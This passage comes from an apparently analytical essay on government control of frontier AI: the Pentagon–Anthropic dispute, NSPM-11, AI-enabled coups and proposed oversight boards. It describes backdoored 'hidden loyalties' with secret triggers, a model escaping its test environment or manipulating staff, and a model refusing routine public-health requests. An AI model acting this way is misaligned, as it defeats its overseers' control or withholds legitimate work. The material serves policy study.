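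Apertus's makers gave up some training data by obeying robots.txt, a file many websites use to tell AI companies not to collect their pages. They applied these requests even to copies of pages collected in earlier years, before the owners had objected. This removed about 8 percent of the English text and 4 percent of the text in other languages. They also filtered out some personal information and toxic content, and still had about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for training.

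Researchers at the Swiss institutions trained small models with and without the forbidden pages to see how obeying the requests would affect what the models knew. General knowledge hardly declined, but knowledge of specialized subjects such as medicine got worse when the researchers left out major publishers.

The makers of Apertus also changed the training to make the model less likely to repeat its sources word for word. A model normally learns to predict every token in a text, but Apertus skipped a small fraction of them, which makes passages harder to memorize. To test this, the makers planted passages from old books in the training data, some of them many times, and then prompted the model to continue them. It did little better on the repeated passages than on passages that were not in the training data.

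On a group of general language tests, the larger Apertus base model averaged 67.5 percent, compared with 67.3 for Meta's Llama 3.1, an open model of the same size from the year before, and 69.8 for Alibaba's slightly larger Qwen2.5. Apertus was clearly weaker than the best open models at mathematics and programming, and far behind the leading commercial systems. The lost data probably explains little of these gaps. Apertus's makers had much less computing power than the big companies and had done less of the later training that improves reasoning.

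So a public developer did accept restrictions that most companies had refused, and it gave up little by doing so. But the restrictions were mainly about respecting copyright, privacy and website owners' wishes. The makers tested Apertus for bias, toxicity and harmful answers, but the model was so weak that they had no reason to delay its release over the dangers that made OpenAI shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. They also had no lead over competitors to lose by delaying.

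Most users have chosen stronger models over Apertus. It has found some customers who care about its origins, and Swisscom, a telecoms company majority-owned by the Swiss state, offers it to Swiss businesses. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, its downloads are a tiny fraction of those of Alibaba's Qwen family. Downloads are a rough measure, since one company may download a model many times and another may serve millions of people from a single copy, but this can't explain such a large gap.

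Even public developers make the same choice. Singapore's government funds SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. In late 2025 the project released a version built on Qwen, a Chinese model, because it gave better results than the alternatives. In 2022, researchers used a French public supercomputer to train BLOOM, a large open model whose license forbade a list of harmful uses. Within a year or so, most developers had moved to better models such as Llama.

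Public money may achieve more when it pays for methods that other developers can copy. Any company can use Apertus's technique against memorization without adopting the model. In July 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under control, with support from partners including Anthropic and Amazon. The fund is about a fifteenth of the $300 million in the example, and its results would be available to every developer, including those that sell nothing to the British government.

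## What do military and intelligence buyers ask for?

Armed forces already pay extra for dependable equipment, because a weapon that fails can kill the person using it. So they might be better customers for AI safety than the civilian agencies that got ChatGPT for a dollar. The US government put its military's demands in writing in January and June 2026. It also fought Anthropic in court over two limits on military use that the company wanted to keep.

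### Speed first

Pete Hegseth runs the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. On January 9, he sent his senior officials a six-page memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). In it, he describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and tells officials that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

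He never defines "alignment". He could have meant that offices shouldn't wait until they all agree, since elsewhere in the memo he uses "aligned" and "aligns" for agreement with government policy. But the memo is about AI models, so he is at least as likely to have meant the word in the AI researcher's sense.

On either reading, Hegseth estimates neither risk and ranks them the same way for very different uses. His seven priority projects include a service that gives AI models to three million staff, and AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. A mistake on a target list does far more harm than one on a travel form, so target lists deserve a slower check.

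Hegseth also wants the military to be using the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and he makes this a "primary procurement criterion". Developers can still test a model for as long as they like before releasing it, but the military has to fit its own testing into the 30 days. Another 90 days of testing would put the military about 3.5 points further behind the frontier on Epoch AI's index. That delay would probably be acceptable for a planning office, but it might not be for a unit defending networks against hackers who already have the newer model. Waiting can also leave the military using an older model with faults that the new one fixes.

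Hegseth ranks only one other quality as highly, a model's "objectivity", meaning that its makers haven't tuned it toward an ideology. He sets no comparable criterion for reliability.

The memo also creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth's list of "blockers" includes testing, certification and the approvals that software needs before it can run on military networks. The board can't waive the law that requires realistic testing of major weapons before full production, but many of the rules for testing an AI model come from the department's own policies, which it can waive. The board helps officials overrule people who would stop unsafe work, unlike the Navy's SUBSAFE program, which gave engineers the power to stop it.

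Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to include an any-lawful-use clause in every contract for AI services within 180 days, or by July 8. Such a clause lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, even if the developer's usage policy forbids it.

### What the president asked for in June

On June 5 President Trump signed a broader order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers the intelligence agencies as well as the Pentagon. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) calls it a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. NSPM-11 replaced a Biden memorandum and its associated guidance, which had prohibited some uses of AI outright, such as taking people out of decisions about launching nuclear weapons.

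Yet Trump also asked for a kind of safety, ordering agencies to ensure that their AI systems are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". A system is steerable if people can shape its internal behavior "to pursue a given set of objectives", and controllable if they can monitor what it does and correct it. AI researchers would recognize both as goals of alignment work. Trump told agencies to prioritize research on these qualities and gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. He also called for a test range for national security uses, if Congress provides the money.

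These are serious demands, but NSPM-11 doesn't specify a test result that would keep a model out of use. It also requires the same agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay". An official who receives a worrying test result could cite the memorandum to justify either waiting or going ahead.

NSPM-11 also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that the military depends on without the government's approval. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, links this rule to the Anthropic dispute, according to a Fudan University analysis. The rule protects soldiers from a supplier who switches off a system in the middle of a battle. It also means that a developer who discovers a dangerous fault after delivery has to persuade the government to shut the model down.

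The national security memorandum on AI requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, although agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell singled out this requirement in its advice to clients, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026).

The best-known document due under NSPM-11 is an update to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated. The 2023 version doesn't ban these weapons, but it requires realistic testing, review by senior officials in most cases, and designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, writes that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and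 recommends updating the definitions rather than starting again.

The update was due on September 3, but the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published it by early December. The new testing methods were due a month after the update and don't seem to be public either. Some of this work may be secret, since NSPM-11 has a classified annex and lets agencies classify their testing methods. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much testing the memorandum has led to.

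### Two things called safety

Military officials and AI developers both talk about safe systems, but they often mean different things. One meaning is assurance, or good evidence that a system will do what its operator wants. The other is a limit on what the operator may do with it. A drone that attacks the wrong truck has failed on assurance, but one that attacks the truck its commander chose has passed, even if the developer or the public thinks no machine should make such an attack.

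Armed forces have good reasons to pay for evidence that an AI system is reliable, because an unreliable one endangers their own troops and may disobey orders. Before the dispute, the Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months and then gave it a Top Secret facility clearance. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also tested each new Claude model before approving it for operational use. A limit on how a system may be used doesn't make it safer for troops or more likely to follow orders, and it takes away one of the commander's options.

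A state may therefore choose to pay for assurance but not for limits. Assurance alone could even increase the danger of power concentration, because a perfectly obedient system would also carry out an abusive order.

In practice the two meanings overlap. A developer may forbid a use because its model isn't reliable enough for it, so the limit has the same effect as a failed test. Safety training can also create limits that nobody intended. In 2025, for example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests. Anthropic then worked with the agency to make the model usable for public health work.

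### Two limits in a contract

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes how the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began. American defense and intelligence agencies started using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon began using a dedicated version, Claude Gov, in March 2025. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for its commercial customers and allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

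Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to enforce its policy. A monitoring tool gave each request a risk score, but it couldn't block anything and Anthropic couldn't read the scores. The limits therefore didn't reduce speed or performance for the Pentagon unless it wanted to do one of the two things they prohibited.

In fall 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its AI service for staff, and asked Anthropic to drop every restriction. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, which is a claim about assurance. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. For example, American agencies can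 buy some location records from data brokers without a warrant, and an AI system could combine millions of them into profiles of individual people.

### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude.

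Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk. This designation is a finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it can exclude the supplier from government systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to the military and the second that it is essential.

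Amodei refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth announced that no company that worked with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He signed the formal designation on March 3.

The reasons came mainly from a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Michael cited the company's refusal of the new terms and its "increasingly hostile" comments to the press. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's part in a recent operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) says news reports connected this complaint to the January raid that captured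 Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael told Amodei in an email about a new draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In the spring, the California court temporarily suspended the government's measures, while the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to do the same for the designation under the second law. The D.C. Circuit weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's needs during a war, as Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts. As MeriTalk explained, the rulings meant that defense contractors couldn't use Claude in their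 Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere, and other agencies could keep working with Anthropic.

Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled for Anthropic on August 27. By then the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could access a model already in use. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and that Hegseth had no legal authority to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic. Lin concluded that officials had punished the company for criticizing them in public. She also found no plausible reason to think Anthropic would sabotage its own model.

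On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao held that the second law covers any supplier able to manipulate a product to deny its function, whether or not the supplier means harm. On their reading, Anthropic's conduct mattered and its motives did not. The company said it had no remote off switch. The judges answered that the military can't use models "trapped in amber", and that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training.

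| Question | California court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Which law? | A 2010 law on buying national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk? | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Manipulation by any person, even with good intentions |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
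| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, it should have had notice first | Yes, a later chance to respond was enough |
| Result | Designation under this law, contractor ban and agency bans set aside | Exclusion from Pentagon systems stands |

The rulings are mostly compatible. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the 2010 law but held that the 2018 law is broader. So the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems, including those its contractors run for it, but may not order those contractors to avoid Anthropic altogether. The two courts do disagree, however, about the government's motive.

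The majority's reasoning could apply well beyond this case. Every developer shapes its models through training, and safety training is one way to do so. If the ability to shape a model counts as a power to manipulate the product, the Pentagon could find a similar risk in any supplier that insists on limits. Judge Karen Henderson warned in dissent that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. She thought Congress did not mean the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

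On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to hear it, because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November, and appeals over both rulings could last for years.

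### What other developers accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised Anthropic's concerns. xAI had reportedly already accepted all lawful uses. OpenAI announced its own agreement hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic.

OpenAI's agreement also allowed all lawful uses, but OpenAI said it contained protections against domestic mass surveillance and against AI directing autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. After public criticism, OpenAI added clearer language on the surveillance of Americans. It also said it would run the model on cloud servers with its own safeguards, and that some staff with security clearances would stay involved. Amodei dismissed these protections as "safety theater" in an internal message that later leaked, but he runs a rival company and was not a neutral judge.

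On paper, OpenAI and Anthropic both ruled out nearly the same two uses. They differed over what should happen when the law permits a use the company opposes. OpenAI relied largely on existing law and Pentagon policy, including Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon must now rewrite. OpenAI said its contract refers to these rules as they stood when it signed, so a looser directive shouldn't weaken the protections. The company may find those protections hard to enforce if the work is classified.

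NSPM-11 now requires agencies to ensure that a company cannot "prevent use of" a military system. A safeguard that OpenAI runs and that can block requests may let the company do this, so OpenAI might also have to either hand control of the safeguard to the government or remove it.

### Who should decide?

Supporters of the Pentagon's position argue from democratic accountability, since voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can remove the head of an AI company. Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, said that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the military can't plan around an essential supplier that keeps control over lawful uses. Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration.

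The government's most persuasive example comes from the contract talks. By Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either limit. No general would want to wait for a company to answer the phone during a missile attack. The requirement was a weakness in Anthropic's offer, even though the company could not have stopped the military from going ahead without permission.

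Anthropic's defenders answer that a government can choose another supplier. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. Lin wrote that the department is free to pick its AI vendor, and Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business. Nearly everyone agrees that the Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude, but they disagree about whether it could also punish Anthropic for refusing.

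In the Industry Trade Associations' *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), software industry groups told the court that the Pentagon was using national security as a pretext in a dispute over commercial terms, and that this destabilizes government contracting. Employees of OpenAI and Google, former judges and former heads of the armed services also filed briefs for Anthropic, while the D.C. Circuit's docket lists only Thayer's brief for the government. These filings show who cared enough to submit a brief, but not whether their arguments are correct.

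A limit costs a developer much more if the government punishes the developer for it as well as ending the contract. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, so losing it would cost at most $100 million a year. Anthropic told the court that the government's measures together would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", and the government offered no evidence against this. If the loss were $3 billion, the two limits would cost Anthropic 30 times as much that year as losing the contract alone. Another developer that saw a one-in-five chance of the same punishment would face an expected loss of $600 million for having any limits at all.

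The government penalized the developer for offering a safer product, whereas a safety-minded buyer would have paid more for it. Lin's ruling reduced the penalty by removing the contractor ban and the bans at other agencies. The D.C. Circuit's ruling left part of the penalty in place, and NSPM-11 lets the government end contracts with uncooperative companies without designating them.

The government's supporters can agree that companies find it expensive to impose their own rules and still think this is good, because they believe elected officials should decide what is lawful and wise in war. That argument is most convincing when Congress has written rules for the technology. Congress has passed no general law on autonomous weapons, so the main American limits on them are in a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite.

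### What the Pentagon gave up, and for what

The dispute is some evidence that a state will accept a weaker system. Hegseth gave up a model whose abilities he admired, and accepted that the military would need up to six months to replace it, in order to keep control over how the military uses AI. The Pentagon has made no comparable public sacrifice in 2026 to get better evidence that a model is aligned.

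The Pentagon did not give up Anthropic's models entirely. In April, according to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Anthropic's more powerful Mythos model. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a risk only weeks earlier, but apparently made an exception because of the model's hacking abilities.

Elsewhere, the government has been willing to slow AI down when the burden fell mostly on others, as when it restricted access to Fable 5 in June. Longer testing would burden the Pentagon itself, because its staff would have to keep using older models. The January memo suggests that Hegseth didn't want to accept that, at least for commercial models. Officials who run weapons programs may be more willing to wait, since those programs have to meet legal testing requirements and their failures are easier to see.

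These choices by one administration don't establish how states in general behave. The US military used Claude under the two limits from 2024 until early 2026, and the Pentagon recorded no supply-chain concern about Anthropic before March 2, 2026. US laws on supply-chain risk and the rivalry with China stayed the same throughout. The main change was in who ran the government and what they wanted, and another administration could change the policy again.

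Britain's Ministry of Defence puts more emphasis on assurance in its published rules. Neither its 2022 principles for military AI nor its 2024 directive ranks speed above alignment. The five principles cover human impact, responsibility, understanding, bias and reliability, and the ministry requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Under the directive, each part of the ministry must name a senior officer responsible for AI and assess the ethical risks of its projects.

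British ministers want speed too, and promised in their 2025 defense review a £1 billion "digital targeting web" by 2027 to help forces find and attack targets faster. Like the Pentagon with Directive 3000.09, Britain prefers to set its own limits through policy rather than accept limits from suppliers. It is unclear from the published rules whether officials would reject a useful model that failed an ethical assessment, or how they would treat a company that insisted on its own limits. Because the rules are policy rather than law, ministers could loosen them without a vote in Parliament.

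## Who would direct an AI system controlled by the state, and what could check them?

If the US government took over frontier AI development, the president would direct it, probably through an official he could dismiss at any time. In Britain, ministers would be in charge, and in China, the leaders of the Communist Party. These leaders already command armies and tax agencies, but they rely on huge numbers of soldiers and officials who can refuse orders. A government that controlled powerful AI might not need as many of them.

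### People who can refuse

On December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The commander of the army's special forces later testified that Yoon had told him to drag lawmakers out of the chamber, but that he had not obeyed. 190 lawmakers voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025, it said the lawmakers could vote so quickly partly because citizens had resisted and because soldiers and police had been slow to act.

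Refusal can also fail. In 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but other commanders obeyed, and the army imprisoned him.

A leader who wants to seize power illegally needs people to plan the operation, watch opponents, control the streets and run the country afterward. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how AI could weaken this check on leaders by eventually doing much of the work. East Germany's secret police employed about 90,000 people full-time to watch a country of 16 million, and any of those employees might have warned a target. A small staff could use an AI system to read everyone's messages.

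A plot that needs fewer people has fewer chances to fail. Suppose a plot needs 100 people, and each has a 5 percent chance of exposing or blocking it. The chance that all of them cooperate is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6 percent. If AI systems replace 95 of them, the chance rises to 0.95⁵, or 77 percent. The true figures would be different because plotters choose people they trust, and officers watch what their colleagues do.

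Copies of the same AI model also behave much more alike than soldiers do. A million copies will probably all obey an order or all refuse it, so the leader needs the obedience of one model instead of a million people.

No government can replace its army with AI today, because people still have to repair drones, guard prisons and deliver fuel. AI will probably replace analysts and clerks long before it replaces infantry, so a leader might be able to rely on AI for surveillance and planning well before being able to use it to occupy a capital.

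### Hidden loyalties

An AI system could be openly loyal to a leader, as an army is to its commander. Davidson and colleagues also warn of hidden loyalties, which someone builds into a model without telling its users. Such a model works normally until a particular situation, such as a disputed election, and then acts for that person.

A hidden loyalty in an AI model could spread widely before anyone noticed it. Someone with access to the training process could add it, and safety tests could miss it because they never recreate the situation that triggers it. The armed forces and civilian agencies might then adopt the model. If the model also helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them, even after the person who added it had left. The loyalty would be a backdoor with an unknown trigger, and safety training usually failed to remove such backdoors in Canale's experiments.

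Having many users makes crude changes to an AI system's behavior easier to detect. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. The company said someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorization. The public noticed almost at once because Grok posts its answers on a social network. A loyalty trained into a model that appeared only in a crisis would be far harder to find, especially if the model were classified and had few users.

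### What a merger takes away

The main safety argument for a single national project is that it would end the race between domestic developers. But merging them would also weaken a check on abuse, because rivals look for faults in each other's products and hire each other's unhappy employees, who may know about wrongdoing. Forethought points out that a merger would leave fewer people with both the technical skill and the incentive to expose it. It thinks someone in a single project could probably install a hidden loyalty in its AI with less risk of discovery.

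It is uncertain how much rivals help today. They can test one another's public models but can't normally examine the weights or the training process, where a hidden loyalty would be easiest to find. They would help more if the law gave outside auditors that access.

A merger would also change who can use the best systems. Competing companies want to sell their strongest models quickly, while a single project could keep its best model private without losing customers. Newspapers, opposition parties, courts and ordinary businesses would then have weaker AI than the government. If the government used its model to draft a misleading legal argument or hide spending in a budget, its critics would have worse tools for detecting this.

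The project and the president would also become less independent of each other. The president has limited time, as Forethought notes, so the White House can work closely with one developer but not with five. The project would then gain access to the government's money, intelligence and legal powers, and the president would gain direct influence over the only advanced AI in the country.

Forethought considers ways to reduce these dangers without abandoning the merger. Many companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell access to them. The law could forbid the project to buy advertising, invest in media companies or lobby politicians, and could require it to publish what its systems can do and what risks they pose. But a company with rivals has to sell its product to survive, while a single project would sell access only because of a policy that officials could reverse. Forethought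 has seen no plan that adequately explains what would stop the project from ignoring such rules once it had become extremely powerful.

The paper tentatively concludes that centralizing would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but it calls this conclusion very uncertain. A merger would add less to that danger if one company would pull far ahead of the others anyway. The conclusion also assumes that regulation can restrain the race between separate companies fairly well. If it can't, the country would give up more safety by keeping its developers independent.

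Even if Forethought is wrong about the overall balance, merging AI developers into a single agency would be harder to reverse than a weak rule on companies. A government could tighten the rule the following year, but it would struggle to recreate independent developers after moving their staff, computers and models into the agency.

### Who can switch the system off?

NSPM-11, a White House memorandum of June 2026, already removes one possible check on the president by requiring that no company be able to disable a military AI system. The rule also protects soldiers from a supplier's interference and keeps military decisions with officials who answer to an elected president.

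Under NSPM-11, a company couldn't stop its model from helping with a coup. Even a brief interruption to the model could matter, since the South Korean crisis lasted only six hours. This check was already weak, because Anthropic had no off switch for the Claude models in the Pentagon's systems, but NSPM-11 ensures that no company will acquire one later.

President Trump's definition of the chain of command offers some protection because it covers people who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". An order to arrest members of Congress for opposing the president would fall outside it. But NSPM-11 gives nobody outside the executive branch the job of deciding what is lawful. Like most presidential orders, it also creates no rights that a person could enforce against the government in court. An agency that makes an exception to the rule on ending contracts with uncooperative companies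 reports the exception to two of the president's assistants.

The Council on Foreign Relations notes that responsibility for AI now lies within the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. According to Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026), this arrangement works only if the people at the top respect institutional limits. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

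Trump's rule applies to companies and foreign adversaries, so Congress could still give an off switch to someone else, such as a court. This could protect the country from both a disloyal supplier and a disloyal president. The military would object that a judge might use the switch at the wrong moment, but a judge has less to gain from doing so than a supplier or a president.

### Elections, courts and private power

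Supporters of state control can answer that an elected government faces checks that a company does not. Voters can remove a president, Congress can refuse to fund a project, and judges can declare an order illegal. Judge Lin temporarily blocked most of the government's measures against Anthropic about a month after Trump and Hegseth announced them, and ruled against the measures in August. Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on NSPM-11, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

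Private checks can be much weaker. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which had a legal duty to put the company's mission ahead of profit, fired Sam Altman. He returned as chief executive five days later, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and most of the board members who had fired him lost their seats. A chief executive could also build a hidden loyalty into a model and then sell the model to the armed forces.

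Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, expects AGI to shift vast economic and political power, perhaps more than nations have, to a few companies that don't answer to the public. He thinks these companies might then take over governments or be taken over by them. Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, which wants to prevent the development of AGI altogether, so he doesn't favor a state project either. If he is right, leaving AI in private hands doesn't avoid a concentration of power.

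Spreading powerful AI very widely is also dangerous, because anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards with further training. Aguirre recalls that when Meta released the weights of its Llama 3.1 model in 2024, a version without safeguards had already leaked. A similar leak of a model that could help design a biological weapon could kill many people.

Having more developers therefore raises both the chance that at least one will expose a serious abuse of power and the chance that at least one will let someone steal its weights. As an invented example, suppose each developer has a 20 percent chance of exposing an abuse and a 5 percent chance of letting its weights be stolen, independently of the others.

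| Separate developers | Chance that at least one exposes the abuse | Chance that at least one loses its weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 5 | 67% | 23% |
| 10 | 89% | 40% |

On these numbers, going from one developer to five adds 47 percentage points to the chance of exposure and 18 to the chance of theft. Going from five to ten adds 22 points to exposure and 17 to theft, a much worse trade-off. A handful of well-guarded developers may therefore offer a better balance than a monopoly or open release. But even five developers might be too many if a single theft could cause a catastrophe.

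Democratic checks also have a weakness, because courts and legislatures have no troops of their own and rely on officials and soldiers to carry out their decisions. South Korea's lawmakers succeeded partly because the soldiers outside held back. If AI systems did the soldiers' work and obeyed only the president, a vote or a court order would have much less force. Elections would likewise protect people only if the losing side gave up control of the AI systems.

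### Seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes the most detailed set of safeguards for a government project. She designed them mainly to stop people from losing control of AI, and leaves concentration of power outside her paper's scope. Some would still hinder a leader who wanted to misuse the project. The last column of the table is an inference from how the US government works and isn't part of her proposal.

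| Safety feature | What it would do | Who could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Require reports on dangerous abilities and protect staff who dissent | Managers who punish dissenters |
| Pause protocols | Let any technical employee halt a training run | Whoever appoints the person who carries out the halt |
| Board oversight | Make major steps depend on the approval of technical experts | The president, by dismissing members, or Congress, by changing the law |
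| Audit and risk monitoring | Check compliance and estimate the chance of catastrophe, using two separate teams | The president, by dismissing the inspector general |
| Geopolitics division | Track foreign projects and plan for crises | Officials who control its intelligence |
| Verification project | Develop ways to check that countries obey an AI treaty | Congress or the president, by withholding money |
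| Automated research plan | Limit the authority and speed of AI systems that do research | Project leaders under pressure to go faster, or a compliant board |

Under the pause protocols, even a junior technician who sees a dangerous sign, such as a model trying to break out of its test environment, could have the training run stopped immediately. A designated colleague would carry out the halt and avoid contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The technician would have to justify the decision to the monitoring teams within an hour. A credible warning would reach the board and a senior official a few hours later, and the board would decide whether to resume. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this with Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord that stops the production line.

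The president could also order a halt to training, for example if another country threatened war over the project. This power seems safe enough because it only allows the president to stop training, but it does little to prevent a coup, since a leader could carry one out with a finished model. To prevent that, someone would also need the power to stop the model's use.

A supermajority of the board would have to approve a new model before and after its main training, before the project used it internally, and before it gained access to new data or systems. Each time, the technical teams would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk was acceptably low. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for a model much more advanced than today's, so she expects her rules to cause pauses.

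She would limit the board to technical safety as far as possible, partly to keep it from becoming too powerful. The board would therefore check whether the system was under control, not what its controllers wanted, so a system that reliably spied on the president's opponents could pass every checkpoint. Her plan provides for emergency shutdowns or military intervention if people inside the project attempt a coup, but neither would help much if the commander in chief were the one plotting it.

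### A board the president can dismiss

Hastings-Woodhouse would appoint the AI board's members in the same way as those of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees American nuclear weapons sites. The president nominates up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The nuclear board can only give advice, so she would have Congress give the AI board binding authority.

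She published her proposal in September 2025. Nine months later, the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) made such a board much easier for a president to control. Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, because her service was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities. The law allowed him to dismiss her only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The court struck down that protection by six votes to three and overruled what was left of a 1935 precedent that had protected independent agencies.

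The majority's reasoning resembles the case for the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic. The Constitution puts the president in charge of the executive branch so that voters know whom to blame, and officials who use the president's power must answer to the president. This is a serious democratic argument, but it leaves a safety board with little independence from the president whose project it oversees.

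The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that Congress can probably no longer protect members of such commissions from dismissal if they exercise executive power. The Supreme Court didn't fully define that power. It gave the example of an agency that enforces a law against private parties, so lawyers could argue that a board overseeing only a government project is different. A court might instead decide that a veto over the president's own project is even more clearly an executive power. On the same day, the Supreme Court let Federal Reserve governors keep their protection because of the bank's distinct history, which a new AI board would lack.

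Congress could still make dismissals less useful to a president. The Congressional Research Service suggests supermajority votes and quorum rules, which require a minimum number of members before an agency can act. Suppose the AI board has five members and the law requires four votes to approve any major training run. If a president fired two opponents, the remaining three members could not approve a run until the Senate confirmed replacements.

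The rule has to make stopping the default. If the board instead needed four votes to halt a training run, the same two dismissals would leave it unable to do so. Similarly, a dismissal and two departures in 2025 left the Federal Election Commission with three members, one too few for a quorum, so it could no longer punish anyone for breaking campaign finance law.

A president with a loyal Senate could fill the empty seats with supporters, and a president willing to break the law could order the training run anyway. The project's staff would know that that order was illegal. The rule would then depend on whether they refused and how much of their work AI systems had taken over.

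Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general to audit the project, but a president could remove that official too. In January 2025, Trump fired about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A judge later ruled the firings illegal but did not reinstate the inspectors.

Whistleblowers would be vulnerable too. Federal employees who say they lost their jobs for reporting wrongdoing can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, but the Supreme Court let Trump dismiss members of that board as well, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Hastings-Woodhouse would let a representative speak for dissenting employees so that they could stay anonymous. That protection is more useful than a right of appeal, because managers wouldn't know whom to punish.

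### AI systems that refuse unlawful orders

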